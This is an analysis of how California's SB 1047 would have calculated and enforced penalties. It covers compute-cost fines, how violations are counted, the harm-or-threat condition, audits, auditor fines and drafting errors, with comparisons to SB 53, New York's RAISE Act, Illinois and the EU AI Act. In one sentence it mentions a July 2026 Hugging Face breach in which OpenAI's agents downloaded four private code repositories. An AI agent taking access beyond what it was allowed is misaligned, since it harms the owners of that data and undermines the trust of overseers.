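The 10^27 model is hypothetical because leading developers now rarely publish their training compute, but it shows how quickly the maximum penalty grows with training compute.

At the lower end, a few cents per chip-hour could have determined whether the developer faced any penalty. At $1.45 per chip-hour, the model in the example costs $100.7 million, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is about $10 million. At $1.43, it costs $99.3 million and the bill does not apply. A developer close to the threshold would have had a strong reason to use the lowest cost estimate it could defend.

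### Which price, and when

The bill valued training compute at "average market prices of cloud compute" but did not specify which prices to average. A cloud company may charge much more per hour for a week's rental than for a three-year contract. If short rentals cost $3 an hour and long contracts $2, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $20.8 million at the short-rental price and $13.9 million at the long-contract price.

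An advantage of using the market price instead of the developer's actual spending is that companies that own their chips, or receive computing power from an investor on special terms, could not have reduced the penalty by showing that they had paid less. The method would have worked less well for a company that trains on chips nobody rents out, because a court would have had to find a comparable chip.

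Under the bill, a developer had to use compute prices at the start of training to decide whether its model was covered, but the penalty depended on prices "at the time of training", which could mean the start or the whole period. The training run in the example would take about 96 days on 30,000 chips, long enough for prices to change. If the price started at $1.50 per chip-hour and averaged $1.35, the model would be covered at a cost of $104 million, but the penalty might be a percentage of $94 million.

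The bill used the developer's own reasonable estimate of the cost of training compute to decide whether a model was covered, but not to set the penalty. For that, the court would have had to determine the cost itself, probably after hearing from economists on both sides. The Attorney General would have needed the developer's computing records to prove the cost, since the bill did not require developers to report their training costs to the state.

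### Whether reinforcement learning and synthetic data counted

The bill did not define "training". But it described a model's weights as parameters "adjusted through training", which suggests that any process that adjusts the weights is part of training.

That would include reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its weights according to the results. Much of the computing power is used during the attempts, when the model is running and its weights are not changing. A developer might have tried to exclude this computing power as ordinary use, but that argument is weak because the attempts serve only to improve the model.

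A better argument for the developer is that reinforcement learning is fine-tuning, which the California Legislature defined as something done to an already trained model. If a model had passed both thresholds before reinforcement learning began, the developer could say that it had finished training a covered model by then and that everything afterwards was modification. But the finished version would have been the one that people used and that did the harm. It would be odd to leave out the stage that gave the model many of its most useful and dangerous abilities.

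The cost of generating synthetic data is harder to include in the penalty calculation. A developer may use an older model to write millions of worked solutions and then train a new model on them. Writing the solutions takes computing power but does not adjust the new model's weights. One could say that this power was used to train the new model in a broad sense, but courts tend to read penalties narrowly and would probably have excluded its cost.

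Suppose the developer in the example uses another 5×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning and 2×10^25 to write synthetic data. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $13.9 million if only the initial training counts, $20.8 million if reinforcement learning also counts, and $23.6 million if generating the synthetic data counts too.

Later laws have settled part of this question, although they use compute only to decide which models to cover. The Illinois General Assembly expressly counted reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward a model's training compute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also count compute from fine-tuning and other modifications. Their definitions do not mention synthetic data.

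A similar problem arises when one company fine-tunes another's model. If the second company spent $15 million on computing power, creating a new covered model, the maximum penalty for its first violation would be $1.5 million on the natural reading. If the calculation also included the $139 million that the original developer had spent, the maximum would be $15.4 million. The smaller figure is fairer to the second company and fits the bill's treatment of the fine-tuned model as a new one. But a company could then have taken a powerful model, removed its safeguards with an expensive round of fine-tuning, and faced a penalty based only on the cost of the fine-tuning.

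### What counted as one violation

SB 1047 did not explain how to count violations, and the count could have affected the penalty more than the price of a chip-hour. For example, a developer might skip one of the two biological-weapons tests in its protocol and release a model that then helps someone make a toxin that injures several people. The Attorney General might allege three violations: failing to carry out the protocol as written, failing to take reasonable care over safeguards, and releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

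A court might have treated all of this as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $13.9 million. It might have found three violations but, because the company had never lost a case before, applied the 10 per cent rate to each, for a total of $41.7 million. Or it might have applied the 10 per cent rate once and the 30 per cent rate twice, for $97.2 million. All three totals assume that each violation separately met the harm-or-threat condition.

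The last total depends on the word "subsequent". In ordinary English it means only "later", and the release did come after the skipped test. But legislatures usually set higher rates for repeat violations to punish companies that have ignored a warning, and a developer with no earlier judgment against it would not have been warned. A court would probably have applied the 30 per cent rate only to violations that followed an earlier case, or at least a clearly separate incident.

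The bill had no daily penalty. If a developer reported an incident ten days late, the Attorney General could hardly have claimed ten violations, because legislatures that want to penalise each day of delay normally write that into the statute.

The clause did not require the later violation to involve the same model. A developer that had paid a penalty over the $139 million model and then broke the law with the $1.39 billion model could have owed up to $417 million.

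### The case for using compute cost

The bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 based the penalty on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. That cost could have included data, electricity and failed experiments, and the parties would have had to argue over which costs belonged to which model. The enrolled bill's narrower base was easier to calculate because it required only the amount of computing power used and its market price.

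Companies would also have found it hard to reduce a penalty based on compute cost by restructuring. A large company can record its revenue in a foreign subsidiary, or put an AI laboratory in a separate company that sells nothing, but neither step would have changed how many operations it took to train the model. The bill would also have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

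Some developers have little revenue. A start-up may spend $139 million of its investors' money on a model before it has a paying customer, and another company may give its model away. A penalty based on revenue would be tiny for both, even if their models were as dangerous as a commercial rival's.

The penalty also rose roughly with the model's capability, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The link is loose, since a better training method can produce a more capable model at lower cost, but it is a sensible reason to set a higher maximum for larger models.

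### What compute cost leaves out

The formula's main weakness is that the maximum penalty did not depend on the amount of harm. The harm-or-threat condition covered any harm to property, however small. In the example, the maximum would have been $13.9 million whether a violation caused $10,000 of damage or $500 million. That is 1,390 times the smaller amount, and a court would surely have imposed much less in that case. But it is under 3 per cent of the larger amount, and no court could have imposed a higher penalty, although the Attorney General could also have sought damages.

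The formula also left out profit. If two companies trained models at the same cost, the maximum penalty would have been the same even if one earned $50 million from its model and the other earned $5 billion. The price of compute at the time of training fixed the base, so the maximum would not have risen if a model trained in 2026 became far more profitable by 2029. Inflation would have slowly reduced its real value.

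The penalty base excluded salaries, which are high for leading researchers, and experiments on smaller models, which can cost as much as the final training run. It is less clear whether the base included failed runs. The computing power used before a crash did help to train the model if the developer restarted from a saved copy, but arguably did not if the developer discarded the weights and started again.

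The computing power used to run the model after training did not count either. This omission matters more now that developers improve models by letting them work longer on each problem, which can make them more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without additional training.

Cheaper computing would have lowered the maximum penalty for a given model, as critics could point out. But it would also have taken some models below the bill's $100 million threshold, and so out of its scope. Because of that threshold, the maximum for a newly trained model could not have fallen far below $10 million while the bill still covered it. Developers have tended to respond to cheaper computing by buying more of it, so the maximum for the largest models might well have risen.

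### Flat caps and shares of turnover

The state laws that followed SB 1047 cap penalties at fixed dollar amounts. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, a large frontier developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements, or not following its own safety framework. The RAISE Act lists the same failures but allows up to $3 million for each subsequent violation. Illinois also uses caps of $1 million and $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

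Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The differences are easiest to see for a company that trained the $139 million model.

| Law | Maximum if yearly revenue is $1 billion | Maximum if yearly revenue is $10 billion |
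|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $13.9 million, then $41.7 million | $13.9 million, then $41.7 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | $30 million | $300 million |

If the company had no revenue, the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply, because both cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's audit requirement has the same threshold. SB 1047's maximum penalty would still have been $13.9 million, and the EU's would be €15 million. SB 1047's penalties would therefore have been comparatively heavy for new companies and light for rich ones.

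Flat caps are much simpler. Nobody has to argue about chip-hours, reinforcement learning or which date's prices to use, and a company can work out its exposure in advance. But $1 million is very little to a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in less than an hour.

Flat amounts of $1 million and $3 million would have roughly matched SB 1047's maximum penalties only for a company that created a covered model by fine-tuning, at a cost just above the $10 million threshold. For any company that trained a covered model from scratch, the maximums would have been at least about ten times higher.

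An earlier version of SB 53 capped civil penalties at $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last week of the session, lists the cut to $1 million and the removal of compulsory audits among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

### How New York copied the formula and then dropped it

The RAISE Act began with a penalty similar to SB 1047's. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) allowed penalties of up to 5 per cent of compute cost for a first violation and 15 per cent for a later one. These percentages were half of California's, but they applied to the total cost of training all of the developer's frontier models, and the Attorney General did not have to show any harm or threat.

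For a developer whose only frontier model cost $139 million, the New York maximums were $6.9 million and $20.8 million. With two such models, they equaled SB 1047's, and with four they were twice as high. A company that had trained many models would have paid more for a violation involving one of them, even if the others were safe. That is hard to justify as a measure of danger, but it reflects the company's size better than the cost of a single model does.

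The New York draft also solved a practical problem in SB 1047 by requiring developers to report their total compute cost to the Attorney General with each annual audit report, so the state would have had the figure before any dispute began. But developers would still have made the estimate themselves, knowing that a lower one meant a lower penalty. Auditors might have checked the estimate, since the reporting duty was in the same section as the other duties they had to examine.

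The formula lasted about ten weeks. Open States, a legislative tracking service, dates the first amended version to 3 June 2025 and the second to 9 June, three days before the bill passed.

| Stage of the RAISE Act | First violation | Subsequent violation | Annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | 5 per cent of total compute cost | 15 per cent | Yes |
| First amendment, 3 June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |
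| Passed, 12 June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | No |
| Amended law, signed March 2026 | $1 million | $3 million | No |

The caps that the New York State Senate adopted on 3 June, $10 million and $30 million, equal 10 and 30 per cent of $100 million, the minimum cost of a model covered by SB 1047 through initial training. The legislators may have had that bill in mind, or may just have preferred round numbers. The change lowered the maximum penalty only for companies that had spent more than $200 million on compute. For a company with $120 million in total compute costs, the maximum for a first violation rose from $6 million to $10 million.

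As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) based the penalty on the severity of the violation. It also limited "compute cost" to the final training run, at published cloud prices. This definition would have settled several questions SB 1047 left open, such as whether to count abandoned runs. But the penalty no longer depended on compute cost, so the definition only affected which companies the bill covered.

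Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating further changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) cites reports that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million penalty, so the $3 million cap for repeat violations looks like a compromise. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also replaced the compute-cost test for large developers with a revenue test. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

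### Whether the penalties would have deterred violations

Lawyers and officials have judged these amounts differently. Pillsbury told its clients that SB 1047's penalties, together with damages and legal fees, made the financial consequences of breaking the law "significant". Anthropic favoured deterrence in its July 2024 letter, but wanted it to come mainly from liability for actual catastrophes. Illinois's Attorney General, Kwame Raoul, was doubtful about his own state's lower caps. He conceded at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law a beginning, as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

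A penalty deters a company that thinks only about money if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it is more than the company would save by breaking the law. Suppose a proper biological-weapons test costs $5 million. A $13.9 million penalty makes the test worth running if the chance of paying the full amount is above 36 per cent. For a repeat violation, with a penalty of $41.7 million, the chance needs to be above 12 per cent. For a fine of $300 million, the EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 2 per cent chance would be enough. A $1 million penalty would not be enough even if the company were certain to pay it.

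Delay can cost a company much more than the test itself. If a new model will bring in $500 million a year, a two-week delay costs about $19 million in revenue. The company would then save money by skipping the test and paying SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation. A penalty of 30 per cent of compute cost would have equalled the revenue lost in about a month's delay, while $1 million is less than the revenue lost in a day.

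This calculation leaves out consequences that might have worried a company more than the penalty. A court could have ordered the company to stop offering the model, which would have cost as much as the delay it had avoided. Injured people might have sued, and business customers might have left. After a real catastrophe, damages of hundreds of millions of dollars would have made a $13.9 million penalty almost irrelevant. The penalty would have mattered most for violations that endangered the public but had not yet injured many people.

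The annual audit would have strengthened the penalty by making violations harder to hide. Suppose the state has a 10 per cent chance of learning of a skipped test without an audit and a 60 per cent chance with one, and that a company always pays the maximum penalty if caught. The audit would then raise the company's expected penalty from $1.4 million to $8.3 million, which is more than the $5 million the test would cost.

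But under SB 1047 the company would have had to pay only for violations that led to harm or a sufficiently serious threat. If one skipped test in 20 did so, the expected penalty with an audit would be about $420,000. A law with a $1 million cap, an annual audit and no such condition, roughly what Illinois has adopted, gives $600,000. New York's original formula, which also had no harm requirement, gives about $4.2 million. For routine violations, the condition could have mattered more than the percentage of compute cost. If a court had accepted that skipping a weapons test was itself a threat to public safety, SB 1047's expected penalty would have returned to $8.3 million.

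## When the Attorney General could sue, and what a failed audit would have cost

The Attorney General could have sued over any violation of SB 1047, but could have collected the compute-based penalty for only some of them. Section 22606(a)(1) of the enrolled text limited that penalty to violations that caused death, bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or the theft or misappropriation of property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A developer that never hired an auditor would have owed no compute-based penalty if that failure met none of these conditions.

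An unfavourable audit report would not by itself have cost the developer anything either, because the Attorney General would still have had to prove in court that there was a violation and that it met this harm-or-threat condition.

### What counted as harm or a threat

The harm could have been far smaller than a critical harm, such as an injury to one person or damage to one computer. But the developer would also have had to break one of its duties, for example by ignoring its own protocol. Most of those duties concerned critical harm, so a developer would not normally have faced a penalty if a swindler had used its chatbot to write convincing emails.

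The Attorney General could have sought a penalty only if the developer's violation, and not just its model, had caused the harm. Suppose a developer published its revised protocol 18 days late, and in the same month a criminal used its model to break into a hospital's computers. The late publication would not have caused the break-in, so the Attorney General would have had to show that some other violation, such as a missing safeguard, had made it possible.

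The wording on bodily harm refers to "another human", but the wording on property does not exclude the developer's own property. If a company neglected its cybersecurity and thieves stole its model's weights, the theft would arguably have met the condition even though the company was the victim. This is sensible because stolen weights can endanger everyone else. The condition might also have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, if a violation of the bill had led to it. In that breach, OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories.

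The bill is less clear about how close a danger had to be. "Imminent" could describe only the risk, so that any threat to public safety would have been enough, or both the risk and the threat. The second, narrower reading is more natural and fits the account of the amendments by Calvin, who wrote that penalties would no longer apply to violations without "harm or imminent risk".

On that reading, if a model had just helped its testers design a dangerous virus and its developer was about to release it, the developer would have met the condition before anyone was hurt. A developer that had skipped the test might not have met it, because the Attorney General would have needed evidence of the danger, and the test would have provided the best evidence. The condition would therefore have given some protection to companies that did not look for problems.

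The penalty would have been available only from 1 January 2026. The bill set no such start date for court orders and damages, so the Attorney General could have sought them a year earlier.

### What a skipped audit would have cost

If a developer skipped its audit and nobody came to harm, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for:

- an order to hire an auditor, or a declaration that the developer had broken the law;
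- damages, including punitive damages;
- the state's legal fees and costs;
- any other relief the court considered appropriate.

Damages would have been worth little, because a missing audit does not usually cost anyone money and California courts award punitive damages only when someone has suffered an actual loss. A court would probably not have used the last item, broad as it looks, to impose a penalty that the Legislature had deliberately restricted.

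The court order would have mattered most, and the state could probably have obtained one more easily than Calvin suggested. Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which would have been hard to show for a missing report. But in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law expressly provides for injunctions and a public body is likely to win its case, courts should start by presuming that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions, and an order to hire an auditor would have been unlikely to ruin a company that had spent $100 million on a model.

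The developer might also have faced a fine under California's Unfair Competition Law, because SB 1047 preserved remedies under existing law. The Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 per violation when a business acts unlawfully, without having to prove harm. The fine would have been trivial unless a court counted one missing audit as many violations.

Suppose an audit costs $2 million and the state's legal fees come to $300,000. A developer that waits for a court order pays $2.3 million if the Attorney General sues and wins, and nothing otherwise. Waiting is cheaper on average unless the chance of the Attorney General suing and winning is above 87 per cent. It might well have been that high, because the Attorney General would have noticed when no report arrived. But the developer would have gained months of delay, and at worst would have paid roughly what it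 would have cost to comply.

Other people bound by the bill did not have this protection. The state would not have had to show harm to fine a cloud company that failed to check its customers or an auditor who broke the audit rules. A developer that retaliated against an employee for reporting a missing audit could have owed up to $10,000 under the Labor Code, but nothing for the missing audit itself under the compute formula.

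### How the August amendments moved the condition

The 3 July 2024 version of SB 1047 already had a harm-or-threat condition, but it limited injunctions instead of penalties. A court could issue an injunction only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat. Any violation from 2026 could lead to a penalty of 10 or 30 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train the model.

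| | 3 July version | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-based penalty | Any violation from 2026 | Only a violation that causes harm or is an imminent risk or threat |
| Court orders | Only if the model has caused harm or is an imminent risk or threat | Any violation |
| Shutdown or deletion of a model | Named as possible orders | Not named |
| Fines on auditors | None | Up to $50,000, $100,000 and $10 million in total |
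| Factors for judging reasonable care | Left to proposed jury instructions | Listed in the statute |
| Technical advice to the Attorney General | From the Frontier Model Division | No body assigned |

If the developer of a $139 million model had skipped an audit once audits became compulsory in 2028, the July text would have let the Attorney General seek $13.9 million but not obtain an injunction making the developer hire an auditor. After the amendments, the enrolled bill would have allowed the injunction but not the money.

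The August version also narrowed the condition by requiring the Attorney General to show that the violation itself had caused the harm. Under the July version, a court could have acted on any violation by a developer whose model had caused harm.

Wiener said the amendments took many of the industry's concerns into account (Fortune, 2024). While he was still negotiating, KQED quoted him as refusing changes "that would make it weak". Calvin gave more specific reasons, saying that the sponsors limited the penalties to answer complaints about "premature enforcement" and simplified the rule on injunctions to bring it closer to existing California law. Calvin described the new condition as a clarification that still protected the public. That is a fair description for reasonable care, but the condition greatly weakened enforcement of the audit, because a company could now ignore a plain requirement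 without risking a serious fine.

### Anthropic's letters of July and August 2024

Anthropic made the most detailed case for the change in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. It objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning the state's power to sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol when no harm had occurred.

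Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol looked like. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic reasoned that if the company that wrote the policy could not foresee how it would work, a state agency that had never built such models might "simply be wrong" about which precautions reduce the risk. Companies would then have to spend money on useless measures, and the industry might settle into bad habits that the law made hard to change.

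Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a weakness in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to try.

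Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state act before harm occurred if a company failed to publish or carry out its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The enrolled bill was more lenient about lying, since a company that lied about following its protocol would not have owed the compute-based penalty unless the lie led to harm or an imminent threat. The bill remained stricter in other respects. It kept the annual audit, which Anthropic's July letter did not mention, and it would have let the Attorney General seek court orders over every duty.

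On 21 August, after the amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. It considered the amended bill about halfway between the earlier version and Anthropic's own proposal, and thought companies like itself could probably manage the burden of complying.

Anthropic's remaining doubts were largely about the audit. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty to take reasonable care, and the Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for them. Anthropic worried that the state could use these audits and rules to bring back some of the early enforcement that the amendments had removed. It thought this was unlikely and that a well-run system could produce good standards, but it feared that a badly run one would draw audits away from the bill's core safety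 questions. It also called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach".

The concern about audits had some basis. An auditor could have reported, before any accident, that a safeguard fell short of reasonable care, and the Attorney General could have used that finding to ask for an injunction. But the finding would not have bound the developer or the judge, so this enforcement would have been much weaker than the penalties Anthropic had complained about in July.

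When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's effort. This harsher description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August 2024 that SB 1047's protocols were flexible policies whose details were up to each company.

### Whether the state should have waited for harm

The argument for waiting until damage occurs before suing is strongest for duties that depend on expert judgement. If competent researchers disagree about whether a filter that blocks 97 per cent of harmful requests is good enough, a large fine for choosing wrongly may lead companies to copy whatever an official has already approved. A developer that expects to pay for actual damage has a reason to find out what works, and it usually knows its own model better than anyone in state government.

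That argument does not apply to the duty to hire an auditor. A court can establish whether a company hired an auditor in 2026 or published the report without a mature science of AI safety. The August amendments still treated this duty the same way as the duty of reasonable care. The Legislature could have kept the condition for disputed questions of care and set a modest fixed fine for missing audits, unpublished reports and late notices. SB 53 later did roughly this for its own reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million and no need to prove harm.

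Waiting for harm before suing is also a serious problem if the harm is catastrophic, because a penalty cannot undo mass casualties and the company may be unable to pay for them. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model contributes to $20 billion in damage. The developer can lose only a tenth of that amount, so if it considers only money, it will spend too little on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it applies even more strongly to a start-up that has spent most of its investors' money on training.

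Anthropic suggested in its July letter that deterrence should appeal to people who doubt catastrophic risk, because they could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against dangers they did not believe in. But the public would bear most of the peril, because other people could die if a developer wrongly dismissed the risk of a biological attack, even though the developer might also go bankrupt.

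Anthropic's own estimates make waiting look even riskier, because the harm could have come before the rules. In August it thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in perhaps two to three years, once best practices were better established. It did want harder incentives alongside published safety plans, because it considered public disapproval a "very soft incentive".

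SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General act before any harm occurred, by seeking a penalty if there was an imminent threat or an injunction for any violation. An injunction is a reasonable response to a danger that officials can see coming. It does little about a company that quietly neglects its precautions for two years, because officials must first learn of the neglect, and the yearly audit would have been their main way of finding it.

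### Fines on auditors

The August amendments added fines for auditors, which the July text did not have. Section 22606(a)(3) set the fines for both auditors and operators of computing clusters at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for any later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

Auditors could have been fined only for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, or for otherwise breaching the audit subdivision or the state agency's rules intentionally or "with reckless disregard". An auditor who deliberately left the assessment of internal controls out of the report could have been fined. If the agency's rules required auditors to read the test logs, so could one who signed the report without opening them. An auditor who read the logs carelessly and missed a skipped test would not have owed a fine.

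These amounts were small for a firm with rich clients. If the auditor in the earlier example charges $2 million a year, a $50,000 fine is 2.5 per cent of its annual fee, and it might easily risk that to keep the client. Federal law is far harsher on the auditors of publicly traded companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, their regulator can fine a firm up to $15 million, before adjustment for inflation, for intentional or reckless violations, and can bar it from auditing such companies. SB 1047 did not let the Attorney General bar an auditor, although a court could perhaps have done so by injunction.

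The $10 million limit makes the fines look larger than they would have been. Even with the maximum fine for every violation, an auditor would have needed 101 related violations to reach it. The limit makes more sense for a cloud company that fails to check hundreds of customers.

### Two mistakes in the auditor clause

The clause on fines specifically mentions an auditor's violation of "paragraph (6)" of the audit subdivision. But paragraph (6) requires the developer to publish the audit report and give the Attorney General access to it, so an auditor could not have violated it. The drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentation, because Calvin's overview describes the new penalties as aimed at auditors who knowingly misrepresent. The Legislature's 22 August version already contained the error, and nobody corrected it before the final votes.

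This mistake would have mattered little, because the state could have fined an auditor who lied even if a court had refused to correct the number. The clause also covers an auditor who intentionally or recklessly violates any provision of the subdivision "other than paragraph (6)". That includes paragraph (7), and an auditor who knowingly writes a material falsehood violates that paragraph intentionally.

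The second mistake is more troublesome. The maximum of $50,000 applies to "a first violation of Section 22604", which is the section on computing clusters. The clause gives no figure for an auditor's first violation. A court could have read the gap in three ways:

- The auditor owes nothing for a first violation, because courts read penalties narrowly and the bill does not set an amount.
- The auditor owes up to $50,000, because the drafters meant the figure to cover everyone in the clause.
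- Only the $10 million limit on related violations applies.

The $50,000 reading is the most sensible. A fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one would be absurd. Having no fine for a first violation would defeat much of the purpose of listing auditors in the clause, since no auditor could be fined for a first lie. The bill's instruction to construe it liberally also supports the $50,000 reading. Still, a court would have had to supply a number that the Legislature left out, which is a bigger step than correcting a paragraph reference, and a good defence lawyer might have persuaded it not to.

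Section 22606 would still have let the Attorney General sue over any violation of the chapter, so a court could have ordered the auditor to correct a false report or awarded damages for losses the report caused. The Attorney General could also have argued that the compute-based penalty applied to auditors, because its text does not mention developers. On that literal reading, an auditor whose lie led to someone's death might have owed up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model it had not trained. A court would probably have rejected that argument because the bill set separate, much lower fines for auditors.

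### Five cases

The table assumes a model whose training compute cost $139 million, a developer with no earlier violations, and the $50,000 reading of the clause on auditors.

| Case | Maximum fine on the developer under SB 1047 | Maximum fine on the auditor | Other likely remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires no auditor, and there is no harm or threat | None | None | An order to hire one; the state's legal fees |
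| An auditor knowingly hides a harmless breach | None | $50,000, then $100,000 | A corrected report or a new audit |
| The developer redacts too much of the report, without harm | None | None | An order to publish a fuller version; legal fees |
| A breach causes damage, first violation | $13.9 million | None, if the audit was honest | Damages, legal fees and court orders |
| The same developer commits another damaging breach | $41.7 million | None, if the audit was honest | Damages, legal fees and court orders |

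In the case of the dishonest auditor, the developer's liability would have depended on what it knew. If it had asked the auditor to leave out the breach, the developer would also have violated the bill, because it would not have obtained the "independent" audit the bill required. But without harm or a threat, the Attorney General could have fined only the auditor, and the developer would have faced a court order and legal fees.

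Excessive redaction would rarely have led to a penalty, because it is hard to trace an injury to a missing paragraph. A penalty might have been possible if a developer had, without a permitted ground, redacted a finding that its model exposed business customers' data, and a customer that would have stopped using the model had it known then suffered a theft.

Causation would also have been the hardest thing to prove in the damage cases. Suppose a developer's protocol requires it to suspend users who repeatedly ask for help with hacking, but it fails to suspend one of them. That user then damages a water company's control system, and the repairs cost $2 million. The Attorney General would have had to show that the suspension would have prevented the attack. If the user could have just opened another account, the developer would have had a decent defence.

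If the state had won, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to $13.9 million on top of $2 million in damages. The penalty would have gone into a state fund that pays for the Attorney General's civil cases, not to the water company. The bill was less clear about who would have received the damages. In July, the Legislature removed language awarding them "to persons aggrieved", and the enrolled bill listed damages without naming a recipient.

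### Liability waivers and affiliated companies

The bill also tried to stop developers from avoiding these costs through contracts. It voided any term that sought to waive liability for a violation, burden its enforcement, or shift it to customers in exchange for access to the developer's products. Without this rule, a developer could have used its standard terms to make any business using its model repay whatever penalties the developer incurred. A small customer would usually have had to accept the terms or go without the model.

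The rule would probably have affected audit contracts too. Audit firms often cap what a client can recover from them, for example at the amount of the fee. If a developer suffered a loss because its auditor had lied, the cap would have restricted a liability "arising from a violation of this chapter", so a court could have ignored it. The rule would not have covered ordinary insurance, because an insurer does not take on the liability in exchange for using the model.

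A second rule addressed the use of corporate structure to avoid liability. Suppose a large company creates a subsidiary, lends it computing power and has it train the model, while the parent keeps the profits. The Attorney General wins a $13.9 million penalty, but the subsidiary has only $200,000 in the bank. SB 1047 would have required the court to hold the affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if it found that they had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the arrangement hindered recovery of the money or enforcement of an injunction.

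California courts can already hold a parent company liable when its subsidiary is a mere shell. SB 1047 would have required them to do so if the Attorney General proved that the companies had been structured to avoid liability and that the structure would obstruct recovery. Proving the purpose might have been difficult. A parent that had set up its AI subsidiary years earlier for tax reasons could have kept its protection, even if the subsidiary could not pay. The rule also would not have helped with an independent start-up that had no rich parent, so it solved only part of the problem of developers that cannot pay a judgment.

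### The audit report as evidence of reasonable care

Most serious cases would have depended on whether the developer took reasonable care. The July version of the bill left the details to jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division would have proposed. The enrolled bill listed four factors in the statute, three about the developer's own planning and conduct and one comparing it with similar developers. Anthropic had suggested that, after a catastrophe, courts consider the quality of the company's plan. The enrolled bill would have applied its factors whenever a court had to judge reasonable care, so they could have mattered in an injunction case before any harm occurred.

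None of the factors was conclusive, so a developer could not have won just by showing that it had followed a good protocol, and the Attorney General could not have won just by showing that a rival's was better. This would have left room for judgement in a new field, but a company could not have known in advance how much care was enough.

An audit report would have been most useful for judging whether the developer followed its protocol, because the auditor would have directly compared the developer's conduct with it. The report's account of internal controls would have helped a judge assess how well the company managed its risks. The report would have been less useful for comparing developers, since each auditor would have examined one company and seen only the public versions of its rivals' protocols.

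Suppose the November 2026 report states that staff skipped one of two biological-weapons tests and recommends that a senior officer confirm every test before release. The developer ignores the recommendation and skips the same test on its next model in 2027, and that model helps someone make a toxin. The report would have shown that the developer knew about the problem. That would have weakened any claim of reasonable care, supported a larger penalty within the maximum, and perhaps allowed punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

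If the same report had instead recorded that staff ran both tests properly and that the auditor found the method sound, the developer would have cited it in its defense. The Attorney General could have replied that the developer chose the auditor, that the audit took place before the 2027 model existed, or that the auditor read the records without repeating either test. A judge might reasonably have given more weight to a report that described such work in detail than to one that recorded only that the auditor was satisfied.

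Neither side could have counted on the court admitting the audit report by itself. Written statements made outside court are normally hearsay when a party offers them to prove that their contents are true. The rule has exceptions, such as for some business records, but the auditor would probably have had to testify and face questions about any opinion on reasonable care. The Attorney General could more easily have used the report to show that the developer had received a warning.

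A developer that skipped its audit would have had no audit report to use in its defense. The Attorney General could have argued that a company that refused a required audit was not managing its risks rigorously. This weaker defense was probably the most serious financial consequence of a missing audit, but it would have mattered only if something else had gone wrong.

People injured by a model could also have used a published audit report in an ordinary negligence claim, although SB 1047 would not have given them a new right to sue. California law presumes a lack of due care when someone's violation of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, but the defendant can rebut the presumption.

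### Critics who wanted more enforcement and critics who wanted less

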